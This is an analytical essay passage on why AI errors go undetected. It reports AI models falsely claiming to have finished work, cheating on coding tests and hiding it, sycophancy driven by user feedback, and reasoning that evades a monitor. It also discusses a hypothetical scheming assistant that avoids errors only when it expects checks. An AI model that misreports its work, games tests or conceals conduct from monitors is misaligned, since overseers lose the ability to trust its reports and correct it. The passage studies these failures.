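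People's approval also shapes AI systems when managers choose which finished model to launch and customers choose which to buy. These choices don't change the model itself, whereas each score in training changes it slightly. But over several rounds, selection can have much the same effect as reward, because developers build the next model with the methods that produced the previously chosen one.

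In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that this reward and the update's other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

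Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27 it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the old version.

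This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment, notes that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and gives no figures for how much the buttons contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Flattery is fairly easy to notice, which is why the correction took only days, but less obvious agreement with a user's mistake could have earned the same clicks.

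Changing the reward alone would not have prevented the launch, because the trial also measured what users liked. Most of the changes OpenAI promised concern how it decides which models to launch. It added sycophancy to its launch tests and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

A benchmark can also favour the wrong model when nobody trains on it directly. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, gives points for each useful thing a reply contains, so longer replies tend to score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's published report on testing its new model, gives scores with and without a correction for length. Without the correction, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 and the older GPT-5 scores 63.1. But GPT-5.1's replies were nearly 50% longer, and with the correction it scores 50.9 to GPT-5's 57.7. OpenAI could correct for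 length because characters are easy to count, but there is no such count for how convincing a wrong answer is.

Much of Kalai and colleagues' argument is about how people choose between models. A developer that soundly rewards its model for admitting ignorance may still fall in the rankings its customers read. Customers who run their own trials may choose no better. If the mouse laboratory tries two tools for a month, and one sometimes says it cannot tell which animals are the right controls, the other will seem more capable until somebody checks its answers against the data file.

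### False claims of success

Testers can count a model's false claims of success by giving it impossible tasks. They know in advance that any report of success is false, which a client with an ordinary task would not know.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-5.5 such a programming task before its release in April 2026. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI reports that the model did nothing deceptive on all of Apollo's other tests for covert action. It also remarked more often than its predecessors that it might be being tested, which makes it harder to know how it would behave with a real client.

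Bowkis and colleagues cite this result next to a figure of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the two numbers measure different things. For the 45% figure, Anthropic gave its models coding problems that had no honest solution and counted how often they tried to cheat the tests, for instance by writing code that passes without doing the job. A model can cheat in this way and then admit it. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary for software developers, lists the card's results for five models, with and without an added instruction not to cheat.

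| Model | Attempts to cheat, by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 attempts. The gap between 45% and 37.5% would then be three attempts, which means little. The drop for Opus 4.7 from 45% to 12.5% is more substantial, and suggests that the model could often have behaved honestly but did not until told to. The instruction does not always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen and mouse, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% by default to 3.8% with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary.

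The published numbers also need checking. Anthropic (2025) corrected the results for impossible tasks in its Claude Opus 4 system card more than three months after the card first appeared.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI also estimated how often false claims would occur in ordinary use. It took real conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and had an automatic grader check for misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about 30% fewer replies than GPT-5.5 that misrepresent what work the model has done, and 10% fewer that conceal uncertainty. These figures are relative changes across everyday chats, so they cannot be compared with the 29% from a task designed to be impossible.

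The same card reports less encouraging results for longer programming work. OpenAI ran a similar simulation on its own staff's coding tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did things a user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at about one task in 400, a count that includes fabricated research results but also unrelated offences such as uploading private data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested the model on software tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* reports that it cheated more than any publicly available model METR had tested, even though the tasks could be solved honestly, and sometimes tried to hide the cheating.

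None of these tests shows what causes the behaviour. Reward is an obvious possible cause, since a program that passes its tests without working receives as much reward as one that works, and Greenblatt's idea of apparent-success-seeking builds on this point. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour comes partly from its greater persistence, which also makes it useful on long tasks.

The false claims may be getting harder to spot in advance. OpenAI uses a second model to monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. On impossible coding tasks, this monitor caught fewer false claims with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. In the cases the monitor missed, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat its broken tools as a temporary problem, or even planned to disclose them, but then sometimes presented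 unverified work as finished.

In one example that OpenAI gives from its own research, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when it knew that it had not. A colleague who read only the draft would have thought the equation was verified. After somebody challenged the claim, the model checked again and found that the script had been given the expected answer and had never calculated it from the integral.

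## Is an unnoticed mistake a failure of ability or of goals?

Suppose that three AI systems hand the mouse laboratory the same report, word for word, with the same wrong control group.

One system has not learned that injections alone can make mice eat less. It therefore treated the mice left in their cages as the obvious comparison group, and it would defend that choice if asked.

Another AI knew about injections, but the weights of the injected mice were in a separate file with missing dates, and matching them up would have been slow and might have failed. Its training had rewarded reports that looked finished, so it used the easier group and wrote up the result.

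The last system is scheming, meaning it strategically pursues a hidden goal. Its goal is to control more of the laboratory's experiments, and it expects good news about the drug to help. It chose the wrong group because it predicted that nobody would open the data file.

The head of the laboratory cannot tell from the report which system wrote it, and she loses the same amount of time and money in each case. But preventing the next error requires a different fix for each system. Adding a sentence about injections to the instructions might be enough for the system that lacked this information, but it would do little for the system that had it and took a shortcut anyway. That system's developers would have to change what they reward, or the laboratory would have to ask about the steps the system is likely to skip.

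Neither remedy is enough for the scheming system, which would pick the right group whenever it expected a check. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for such systems. If training fails to give a system the right goals, they want developers to treat it as an untrusted insider, limit its access and monitor what it does. They also warn that training a system on what the monitor catches could teach it to hide bad behaviour.

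A more capable system doesn't automatically behave better. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested AI agents on computer tasks with extra instructions planted in the files, some of which helped with the user's task while others asked for things the user had not requested. GPT-5.5 was the best at the tasks but comparatively poor at ignoring the unrequested instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 ignored them nearly as well as its ability would suggest. The test measured unrequested work rather than false reports, so it is only indirect evidence about the corner-cutting system.

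### Telling the three apart

The laboratory could run some simple tests once it suspected an error. These are the expected results, though real systems will be less clear-cut.

| Test | It did not know | It cut a corner | It was scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a new session which control group suits an injection study | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer, unless it hides what it knows |
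| Ask whether the report used the right group | Says yes | Often admits that it did not | Denies it or offers an excuse |
| Announce that a statistician will redo the analysis | Same error | Fewer errors | No error |
| Compare many reports | Errors point in no particular direction | Errors make the work look complete | Errors serve its aim and occur where checks are weak |

The direction of a system's errors is the easiest of these to measure, but it can mislead. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sorted questions by whether the open model Qwen3-32B got them right more than half the time. The model answered questions that it usually got wrong in 20% of cases, and declined questions that it usually got right in only 3.4%. Its errors lean towards answering, but a model that overestimates its ability would show the same lean as one that has learned to answer even when it is likely to be wrong, and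 such overestimation is arguably another gap in knowledge.

A log of the system's work seems to offer better evidence, because it may show that the system saw the problem. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts at tasks by twelve models. In 21 of them, a test the agent ran printed the fault, but the agent made no edit to correct it in any of its four submissions. In another 5, the agent never ran the test that would have revealed the fault.

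The agent may not have known about the fault in those 21 attempts, because an agent can print an error message without understanding what it implies. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* treats the 21 cases as failures to use evidence, and finds that such evidence helps only a model that can work out which rule it has broken. By contrast, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, has a category for agents that submit a wrong result despite explicit evidence that it is wrong, and describes them as doing so knowingly. A language model assigned the HiL-Bench labels. The labels were almost perfectly consistent across runs, and people spot-checked them, but neither fact can establish what an agent understood.

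Examining a model's internal activity does not yet settle the question either. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and gave them to small Qwen and Llama models. Given one corrupted chain and one clean one, a probe of a model's internal activity could pick out the corrupted one more than 98% of the time. Among the corrupted chains, though, the probes were almost useless for predicting which would end in a wrong answer. The models' internal activity reflected the error, but this did not determine whether they recovered from it. Asking the models how confident they were did not help, because they mostly gave one of two extreme values and were wrong about equally often with either. These were small models with planted errors, so larger models may differ. Still, a positive reading from a probe would be poor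 evidence that a system had deliberately concealed something.

### What Greenblatt saw

Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research describes many cases in which AI models seemed to cut corners. He had mostly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when people couldn't immediately see whether it had done them. Its reports contained long lists of accomplishments, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned gaps vaguely or not at all. These problems were worst on big, difficult tasks that were hard to check with a program.

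Some of the failures he describes would have been easy for the AI to report. In one case, he had an AI set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI told him the job was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. When he asked, the AI already knew that the script had failed.

His most detailed example is a refactoring job, which means reorganising a program's code. He asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other things while waiting for a result, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a plan that included testing. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way for users to interrupt the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they tested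 had not changed.

The model's summary called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. That was true, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from it that the program still worked the old way. The model did not mention this when Greenblatt asked how things worked, but when he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of the job, again without saying so.

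Another user described much the same experience with Opus 4.6 in the comments on the Redwood Research post. The model would add a new function beside the old one, move some of the code over and report that the job was complete.

When Greenblatt asked an AI "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically said no immediately. He thinks the AI may have known at some level that it had not finished, but he is unsure whether it could access that knowledge while it worked. The question may also have made it look again. Some questions also suggest an answer. When he once asked an AI to look for issues in something that had none, it kept asking him where the issue was. A fair test would therefore ask the same question after jobs that the AI had finished, to see whether it said no to those as well.

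An AI may not admit its mistakes either. One of the comments quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude's help. After Claude said it could find no more mistakes, Schwartz discovered that it had dropped some of the uncertainties from a plot and smoothed the curve to make it look nice.

Greenblatt's account is good evidence that the behaviour exists, but weak evidence of how common it is or which model is worse. He is an expert user, but he is one person, and he says his work is unusual because he often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they can manage. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see less of this behaviour. He also made no controlled comparison. He saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had started giving the AI different tasks at about the time Opus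 4.6 came out.

### Misalignment without a hidden goal

Greenblatt calls this behaviour misalignment because he suspects it comes from apparent-success-seeking, a drive to look successful, and not only from a lack of skill. He imagines a jumble of habits that scored well in training, such as skipping a part that might visibly fail, and a readiness to believe convenient excuses. He compares these habits to subconscious drives in people, and does not think the models have a coherent secret goal or intend sabotage.

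Some of Greenblatt's best evidence comes from the excuses a model made when an AI reviewer told it that it had left something out. The model would often plead time constraints that did not exist, or call the missing part future work. Ignorance does not easily explain why a model would invent a deadline. Greenblatt also required the model to write a sentence, before it could stop, confirming that it had completed everything, and it sometimes wrote the sentence when this was untrue. Yet he says that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, so he finds it hard to say how deliberate such statements are.

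One commenter thought his diagnosis was too generous, since a system trying as hard as it could to do whatever training rewarded would behave this way. Another objected to his remark that a human colleague who acted like this would seem pathologically dishonest. If 100 junior programmers each made the same beginner's mistake once, nobody would call young people pathological. An AI that starts each session fresh may be more like those 100 beginners than like one colleague who never learns.

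Greenblatt concedes that for many of his examples, it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is ability, and that some could be innocent mistakes that more capable models would stop making. When a model quietly relaxes the conditions of a hard task, he suspects a mixture of misunderstanding the conditions and failing to check whether the change was reasonable. When it avoids testing a whole program from start to finish, it may be avoiding bad news, or it may just be bad at that kind of testing. He is more confident that the problem is alignment when an agent cheats and then leaves this out of its report.

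### The innocent error

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, drew a different lesson in the comments on the Redwood Research post. He distinguished two problems with plans to hand alignment research over to AI. An AI may not try very hard because it cares more about something else, such as appearing to succeed. Or it may try hard and make innocent mistakes because it isn't good enough at the work.

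He suggested that the innocent mistakes could be the more serious problem because they are harder to see. Overselling shows up even in fairly easy tasks, where users notice it and complain, so companies have a reason to remove it. If they succeed, the AI will seem well aligned, but on the hardest problems it will still produce flawed solutions that look good both to people and to itself.

Most of the tests in the table would then find nothing wrong. If the head of the laboratory asked an honest but ignorant system about its control group, it would sincerely tell her that the choice was right. Its honesty about everything else might even lead her to check less. The best remaining test would be to ask it a question about control groups that she could already answer, but in work that is hard to check, she may not know which question to ask.

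However, an honest system does not try to get errors past its reviewers, so a second system with different gaps in its knowledge has a fair chance of catching them. An honest system can also flag the steps it was unsure of, if it can tell, whereas Greenblatt's models almost never expressed doubt about their own work. Wei Dai's argument is strongest where every available reviewer has the same gap.

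His view is closer to Greenblatt's than their labels suggest. Greenblatt expects a future he calls "Slopolis," in which even highly capable AIs do poor work that looks good in areas that are hard to check. He allows that the AIs might not know their work is poor, and that the cause might be mostly a lack of ability.

### Where the line falls

Shah and colleagues call an AI misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intentions, and say it has made a mistake if it did not know that harm would follow. An AI is misaligned, for example, if it gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. An AI that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake.

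They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any case in which the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training. That reason could be an instinct the system could not put into words, or a reward that favoured the wrong thing. Apparent-success-seeking therefore counts as misalignment even without evidence that the AI had a plan. Some sincere beliefs count too. In one of their examples, a stock-trading AI is rewarded in training for making money and punished only when it is caught trading on inside information, so it might come to believe sincerely that its trades are legitimate.

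Under this definition, whether an ignorant system's error counts as a mistake or as misalignment seems to depend on where the ignorance came from. If the laboratory's data file had the wrong labels, or the system had never learned about injections, its report contains a mistake. But if raters had repeatedly approved reports with the easier comparison until the system came to believe that comparison was correct, the same report would seem to be a product of misalignment. The system would still be honest and pass any test of sincerity, and its error would still fit Wei Dai's description of an innocent one.

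Whether an error is labelled a failure of ability or of goals affects how much attention it gets. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the scope of their plan because they think severe harm from them is much less likely. Their main remedy is to make systems more capable. Where that is not enough, they suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, verifying its actions before they take effect and deploying it in stages. These precautions are sensible when somebody can recognise the failure, but staged deployment cannot remove a fault that nobody identifies. They also acknowledge that an overseer who knew everything the AI knew would still miss harm that the AI had not foreseen. They find severe harm from mistakes most plausible in two settings, one of which is novel scientific research. Their concern there is dangerous discoveries rather than false conclusions, but an AI's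 ignorance would be just as hard to spot in either case.

It helps to judge an error separately from the system's report of it. Opus 4.5 may have been unable to finish the refactoring, which would be a capability error. Describing the unfinished work as an "additive approach" is harder to excuse, since the model could identify what was missing as soon as somebody asked. An undetected error is an accident without misalignment if the system lacked the information or skill to avoid it, its training did not favour the error, and it honestly reported what it could tell. If the system noticed the problem and left it out to make the work look better, the omission is misalignment even without a scheme.

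Some cases fall between a failure of ability and a failure of goals, including the agents that printed a fault and did nothing about it, the models that overestimate themselves, and the systems that learned a false belief from their raters' approval. The line between these failures and scheming can also shift. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* examines systems that seek whatever made them do well in training, a motive closely related to apparent-success-seeking. It warns that such motives may start out unambitious and develop into longer-term, coordinated misalignment while the systems are in use.

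All the evidence on whether real errors are failures of ability or of goals comes from errors that somebody eventually caught. When an AI oversells a program, the user finds out by trying to run it, but an honest error in a report that nobody can test may never be found. Honest errors could therefore make up a larger share of undetected errors than of the errors people have described.

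## Do undetected errors become rarer as models improve?

People who say that better models won't get rid of undetected errors may mean any of three things. The first is that the rate won't fall, so 1,000 reports from a new model will contain as many undetected errors as 1,000 from an old one. The second is that undetected errors will make up a growing share of all errors, which can happen even as they become rarer. The third is that the total harm won't fall, because AI will do more work, and more important work, as it improves.

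Two formulas keep these claims apart:

undetected rate = error rate × miss rate

expected harm = volume × undetected rate × average harm

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain a mistake, and the miss rate is the share of those mistakes that get past every check. Volume is the number of outputs that people rely on, and average harm is how much harm an undetected error does on average.

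Suppose the mouse laboratory replaces its AI system with a better one. The new system makes a quarter as many errors, but they are subtler, and reviewers miss three times as large a share of them.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 90% |
| Errors per 1,000 outputs | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 140 | 5 |
| Errors undetected | 60 | 45 |

The rate of undetected errors has fallen by a quarter, but their share of all errors has tripled. If the laboratory likes the new system enough to order ten times as many analyses, it will receive 450 undetected errors instead of 60. If each error does as much harm as before, the total harm will be 7.5 times as great.

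The undetected error rate stays the same if the miss rate rises by the same factor as the error rate falls. Here the miss rate would have to quadruple from 30% to 120%, which is impossible. In general, undetected errors on the same work must become rarer once models improve enough that the new system's error rate (5% here) is lower than the old system's undetected error rate (6%), even if reviewers catch nothing.

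Total harm returns to its old level much sooner. Since the undetected error rate has fallen to three quarters of its old value, volume times average harm per undetected error only has to grow by a third. If average harm stayed the same, a laboratory that went from three analyses a week to four would cancel the whole reduction. It would also receive more correct analyses, so a rise in total harm does not mean that it should go back to the old system. The rise matters most where a single error can do more damage than many correct results can make up for.

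Errors are scale-resistant if, as models become more capable, they become rarer much more slowly than visible errors or do not become rarer at all. In the example, the errors that reviewers catch fall by 96% and the ones they miss fall by only 25%, so the undetected errors are scale-resistant. Their share of all errors rises almost automatically when developers correct whatever reviewers find, as with the obvious and subtle errors in the earlier example. It is harder to say whether their rate falls, because that depends on how the error rate and the miss rate change together.

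### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Undetected errors can become more common even as a model gets more questions right. When a model says it does not know an answer, or produces gibberish, the user will notice and look elsewhere. If the model learns to give plausible wrong answers where it used to produce gibberish, the user loses that warning.

Early language models developed in roughly this way. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA models. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reworking information such as a timetable. The researchers sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and replies that avoided the question.

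Larger models with more training on instructions and human feedback gave more correct answers. But the models with this extra training also avoided fewer questions and gave wrong answers more often than the models without it. People who judged the replies often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions.

People could not protect themselves by checking only the answers to difficult questions, because the models still failed at some easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and even at the easiest level, no LLaMA model got 60% of the questions right. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and so trusts it with "Add 3913 and 92," which it gets wrong. Nobody would have used the earliest models for addition, because their mistakes were so obvious. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial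 intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, co-author Wout Schellaert concluded that user supervision was not the solution, since people rely too much on the models and cannot recognise wrong results.

However, the researchers counted text as avoidance even if it merely happened not to answer the question, which is common in models trained only to predict text. Some of the shift from avoidance to error therefore came from models that had learned to attempt an answer. This hardly affects the miss rate, because people don't mistake rambling for an answer, but it makes the study weak evidence that better models become less willing to admit ignorance. All the models are also at least three years old.

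More recent models often decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know about people, places and other subjects in a large database of facts, found that OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. Two older, smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, seemed to know about equally much, since each gave descriptions that matched the right subject for 38.8% of the questions. But Llama answered 30.0% of the questions wrongly and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined nearly a third and Gemma almost none.

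A model's error rate therefore depends on how readily it guesses as well as on its knowledge. Developers can influence how readily a model guesses, and they do not all make the same choice. In the AA-Omniscience results described earlier, GPT-5.5 guessed far more often than Claude Opus 4.7 when it lacked the answer, although both were leading models in 2026. Companies also have a reason not to make their models too cautious, because customers will not pay much for a model that declines half their questions.

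Ideally, models would decline only the questions they would otherwise get wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist and found that the models most likely to decline these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer in 7.3% of cases and the more recent Gemma 3 in 73.3%, so a newer release does not guarantee more caution. These are small or older models that anyone can download, and the best current systems may behave differently.

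The wording of the question also mattered in *PhantomBench*. The models made something up 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. They could often tell that a concept was not real but explained it anyway if the question assumed it existed. Most requests for work also make assumptions. When the head of the mouse laboratory asks how much weight the treated mice lost compared with the controls, she assumes the controls are the right ones.

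In some fields, the best models now make few errors on examination questions, but asking a second model may be less likely to catch the errors that remain. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but on the hardest ones, models from different families gave the same wrong answers. Anyone comparing two models' answers to those questions would have seen agreement and might have trusted it. The results cannot show whether the models had learned from the same flawed sources, and some agreement would arise by chance. If a question has three wrong options, two models that each pick a wrong one at random will pick the same one a third of the time.

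All three tests compared answers with a key, so they measured the error rate and not whether a person would have noticed the errors. The evidence about the miss rate is older or less systematic. Wen and colleagues showed that training on a flawed reward can raise the miss rate, but they used small models. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gives his impression that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where checking is hard. If he is right, the miss rate is rising, but his impression is not enough to establish whether it is rising fast enough to offset the fall in errors.

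Reviewers may also become less careful. In the opening example, they found an error in about one in seven of the old system's reports, compared with one in 200 of the new system's. A reviewer who has read 100 reports without finding an error will be tempted to skim the next, so reviewers will miss a larger share of errors even if the errors are no subtler than before.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

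Errors that vary from run to run are easier to catch than errors that repeat, but only for people who run the analysis more than once. If the laboratory ran the same analysis ten times and the AI chose the wrong control group in three of the runs, the reports would disagree and somebody would ask why. The same mistake in all ten runs would probably go undetected, because the reports would agree.

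*Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models by having each assess medical students' work three times. Several models made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. A tester who ran one of these models only once, and saw a successful run, would have ranked it among the best.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the consistency of errors changes as models improve. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

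error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's "error-incoherence."

For programming tasks, each test was scored 1 if the model's program passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose a model passes a certain test in 90% of its runs. Its average score is 0.9, so bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total error is 0.10, and 90% of it is variance. A model that passes in only 10% of its runs has the same variance, but its bias² is 0.81, so just 10% of its error is variance. The worse model therefore counts as more coherent under this measure, because it fails nearly every time.

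The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes, usually with at least 30 runs per question. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent or about as consistent, and the trend was noisy.

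Difficulty could explain the result, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were substantially less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this does not settle the matter. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can make any of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then produce a wider range of answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Another result from the hot mess study supports this doubt: when the researchers themselves gave the models more room to reason, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. The study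 shows that long reasoning goes together with inconsistent errors, but not that it causes them.

The measure also describes how much of a model's error comes from variance, not how often the model is wrong. The LessWrong user RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would hardly ever go wrong, but it would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance. Members of the research team replied in the comments that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors between runs, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results implied about superintelligent AI. They defended the finding as evidence about what failures will look like when they occur.

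The study did not directly measure how often people miss errors, because nobody in it tried to catch them. Someone who sees only one run can find a random mistake entirely convincing, but the results suggest which errors would remain if people ran everything several times. When the researchers averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers in the group and bias stayed the same. Averaging would protect the laboratory against a system that occasionally picked the wrong control group, but not against one that always did.

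The team measured bias only on tasks with a clear right answer, and they believed the models' training had rewarded the right things. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting errors will come to dominate as other errors shrink. Training does this when the graders of hard-to-verify work reward convincing mistakes. The team's experiments did not test the prediction, but it gives a reason to expect such mistakes to outlast ordinary ones.

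### Does skill carry over to unchecked work?

If training on problems that people can check makes an AI system better at experimental design, the system should also make fewer mistakes in reports that nobody checks. Anyone who expects undetected errors to persist has to explain why the improvement would not extend to unchecked work.

If undetected errors become rarer as models improve, that is a serious objection to the whole argument. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, bears on this question in discussing AI "slop," meaning output that looks good at first glance but is poor or wrong. Demski describes asking language models to prove new mathematical claims. The proofs looked plausible, but on close reading one step assumed what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5's proofs were the first to fool him for a while, and he took even longer to find the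 holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1. He concluded that when the models could not give an answer that was both convincing and correct, they strongly tended to give a convincing one.

A commenter replied that an AI that produces slop is almost the same as an AI that does not work very well, and that slop will therefore go away as systems become stronger. The commenter also argued that a sloppy AI should be bad at everything difficult, including research on how to build better AI. Its ideas for improving itself would sound good but fail, so it could hardly become powerful while remaining sloppy.

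Demski answered that people can quickly test whether an idea improves an AI system in the short term. They keep the ideas that seem to work, including some that will cause trouble much later. A system can therefore become very good at work with fast feedback and stay poor at work whose results take years. He had watched a programmer call a new coding tool magical after a few simple examples and then lose enthusiasm over the next few hours. He expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, before they notice the problems.

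The commenter is right that on any single task, slop is just poor performance. But a system can be strong at one task and weak at another, so the disagreement is about how far skill at checked work carries over to unchecked work. Demski's evidence is limited to one programmer's experience over an afternoon and proofs by models that are now old. Mathematics may also be where the problem is easiest to solve. He notes that he could ask for a proof that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model could not supply one.

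In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He compares this to the history of text prediction. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction and did not do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and could do things that nobody had trained it to do, such as sensibly continuing a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei thinks training by reward is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code, then to many other tasks, with wider generalisation at each stage.

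Amodei runs a company that sells these models, and in this part of the interview he gave no measurements of performance on unverifiable work. The comparison with GPT-2 is still reasonable. He put the chance of AI matching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and said his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with him but adds that models do somewhat less well on tasks unlike those they trained on. If so, undetected errors would become rarer, but more slowly than the errors people can see.

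The effect of better generalisation also depends on what carries over. Of the three systems that might have written the mouse report, the one that lacked knowledge about injections would benefit most, because better training in experimental design would help it everywhere. The one that cut a corner had learned to produce reports that looked finished. Training on many more tasks could make it thorough, but if some of those tasks reward the appearance of success, it could also spread the habit to new kinds of work. Better generalisation would do little about the scheming system, which can already do the work properly.

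### Better models get harder work

People may receive more undetected errors from a new model even if it makes fewer on every kind of task, because the tasks they give it will change.

In the opening example, 4.5% of the new system's analyses contained an undetected error, compared with 6% of the old system's. Suppose the laboratory now trusts the new system to design whole studies, which it never let the old one do, and that these designs make up half the system's work. The system gets 12% of them wrong and reviewers again miss 90% of the errors, so 10.8% of the designs contain an undetected error. The rate across all the new system's work is then 7.65%, higher than the old system's 6%, even though the new system is better at everything.

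The comparison is a little unfair to the AI because it leaves out the errors scientists made when they designed the studies themselves. Handing over the work has made the laboratory more reliable if its scientists used to make errors that their colleagues missed in 15% of designs, but less reliable if that rate was 5%.

Something similar happened between two models that Greenblatt used. Claude Opus 4.5 could take in about 200,000 tokens at once and tended to abandon large jobs as it approached that limit. Opus 4.6 could take in a million and left jobs badly unfinished much less often. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the larger limit, because Opus 4.6 still tended to stop early, typically between 500,000 and 700,000 tokens. The problem would therefore have largely disappeared for jobs of the old size but returned when users gave the newer model larger ones.

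For this reason Greenblatt doubts that a fixed set of tests can show whether the behaviour is improving. In his experience it is worst on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves with every release, so a test that was hard for last year's model may be easy for this year's. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt replies that companies work to improve those same measures, so the scores would rise whether or not the model behaved better elsewhere.

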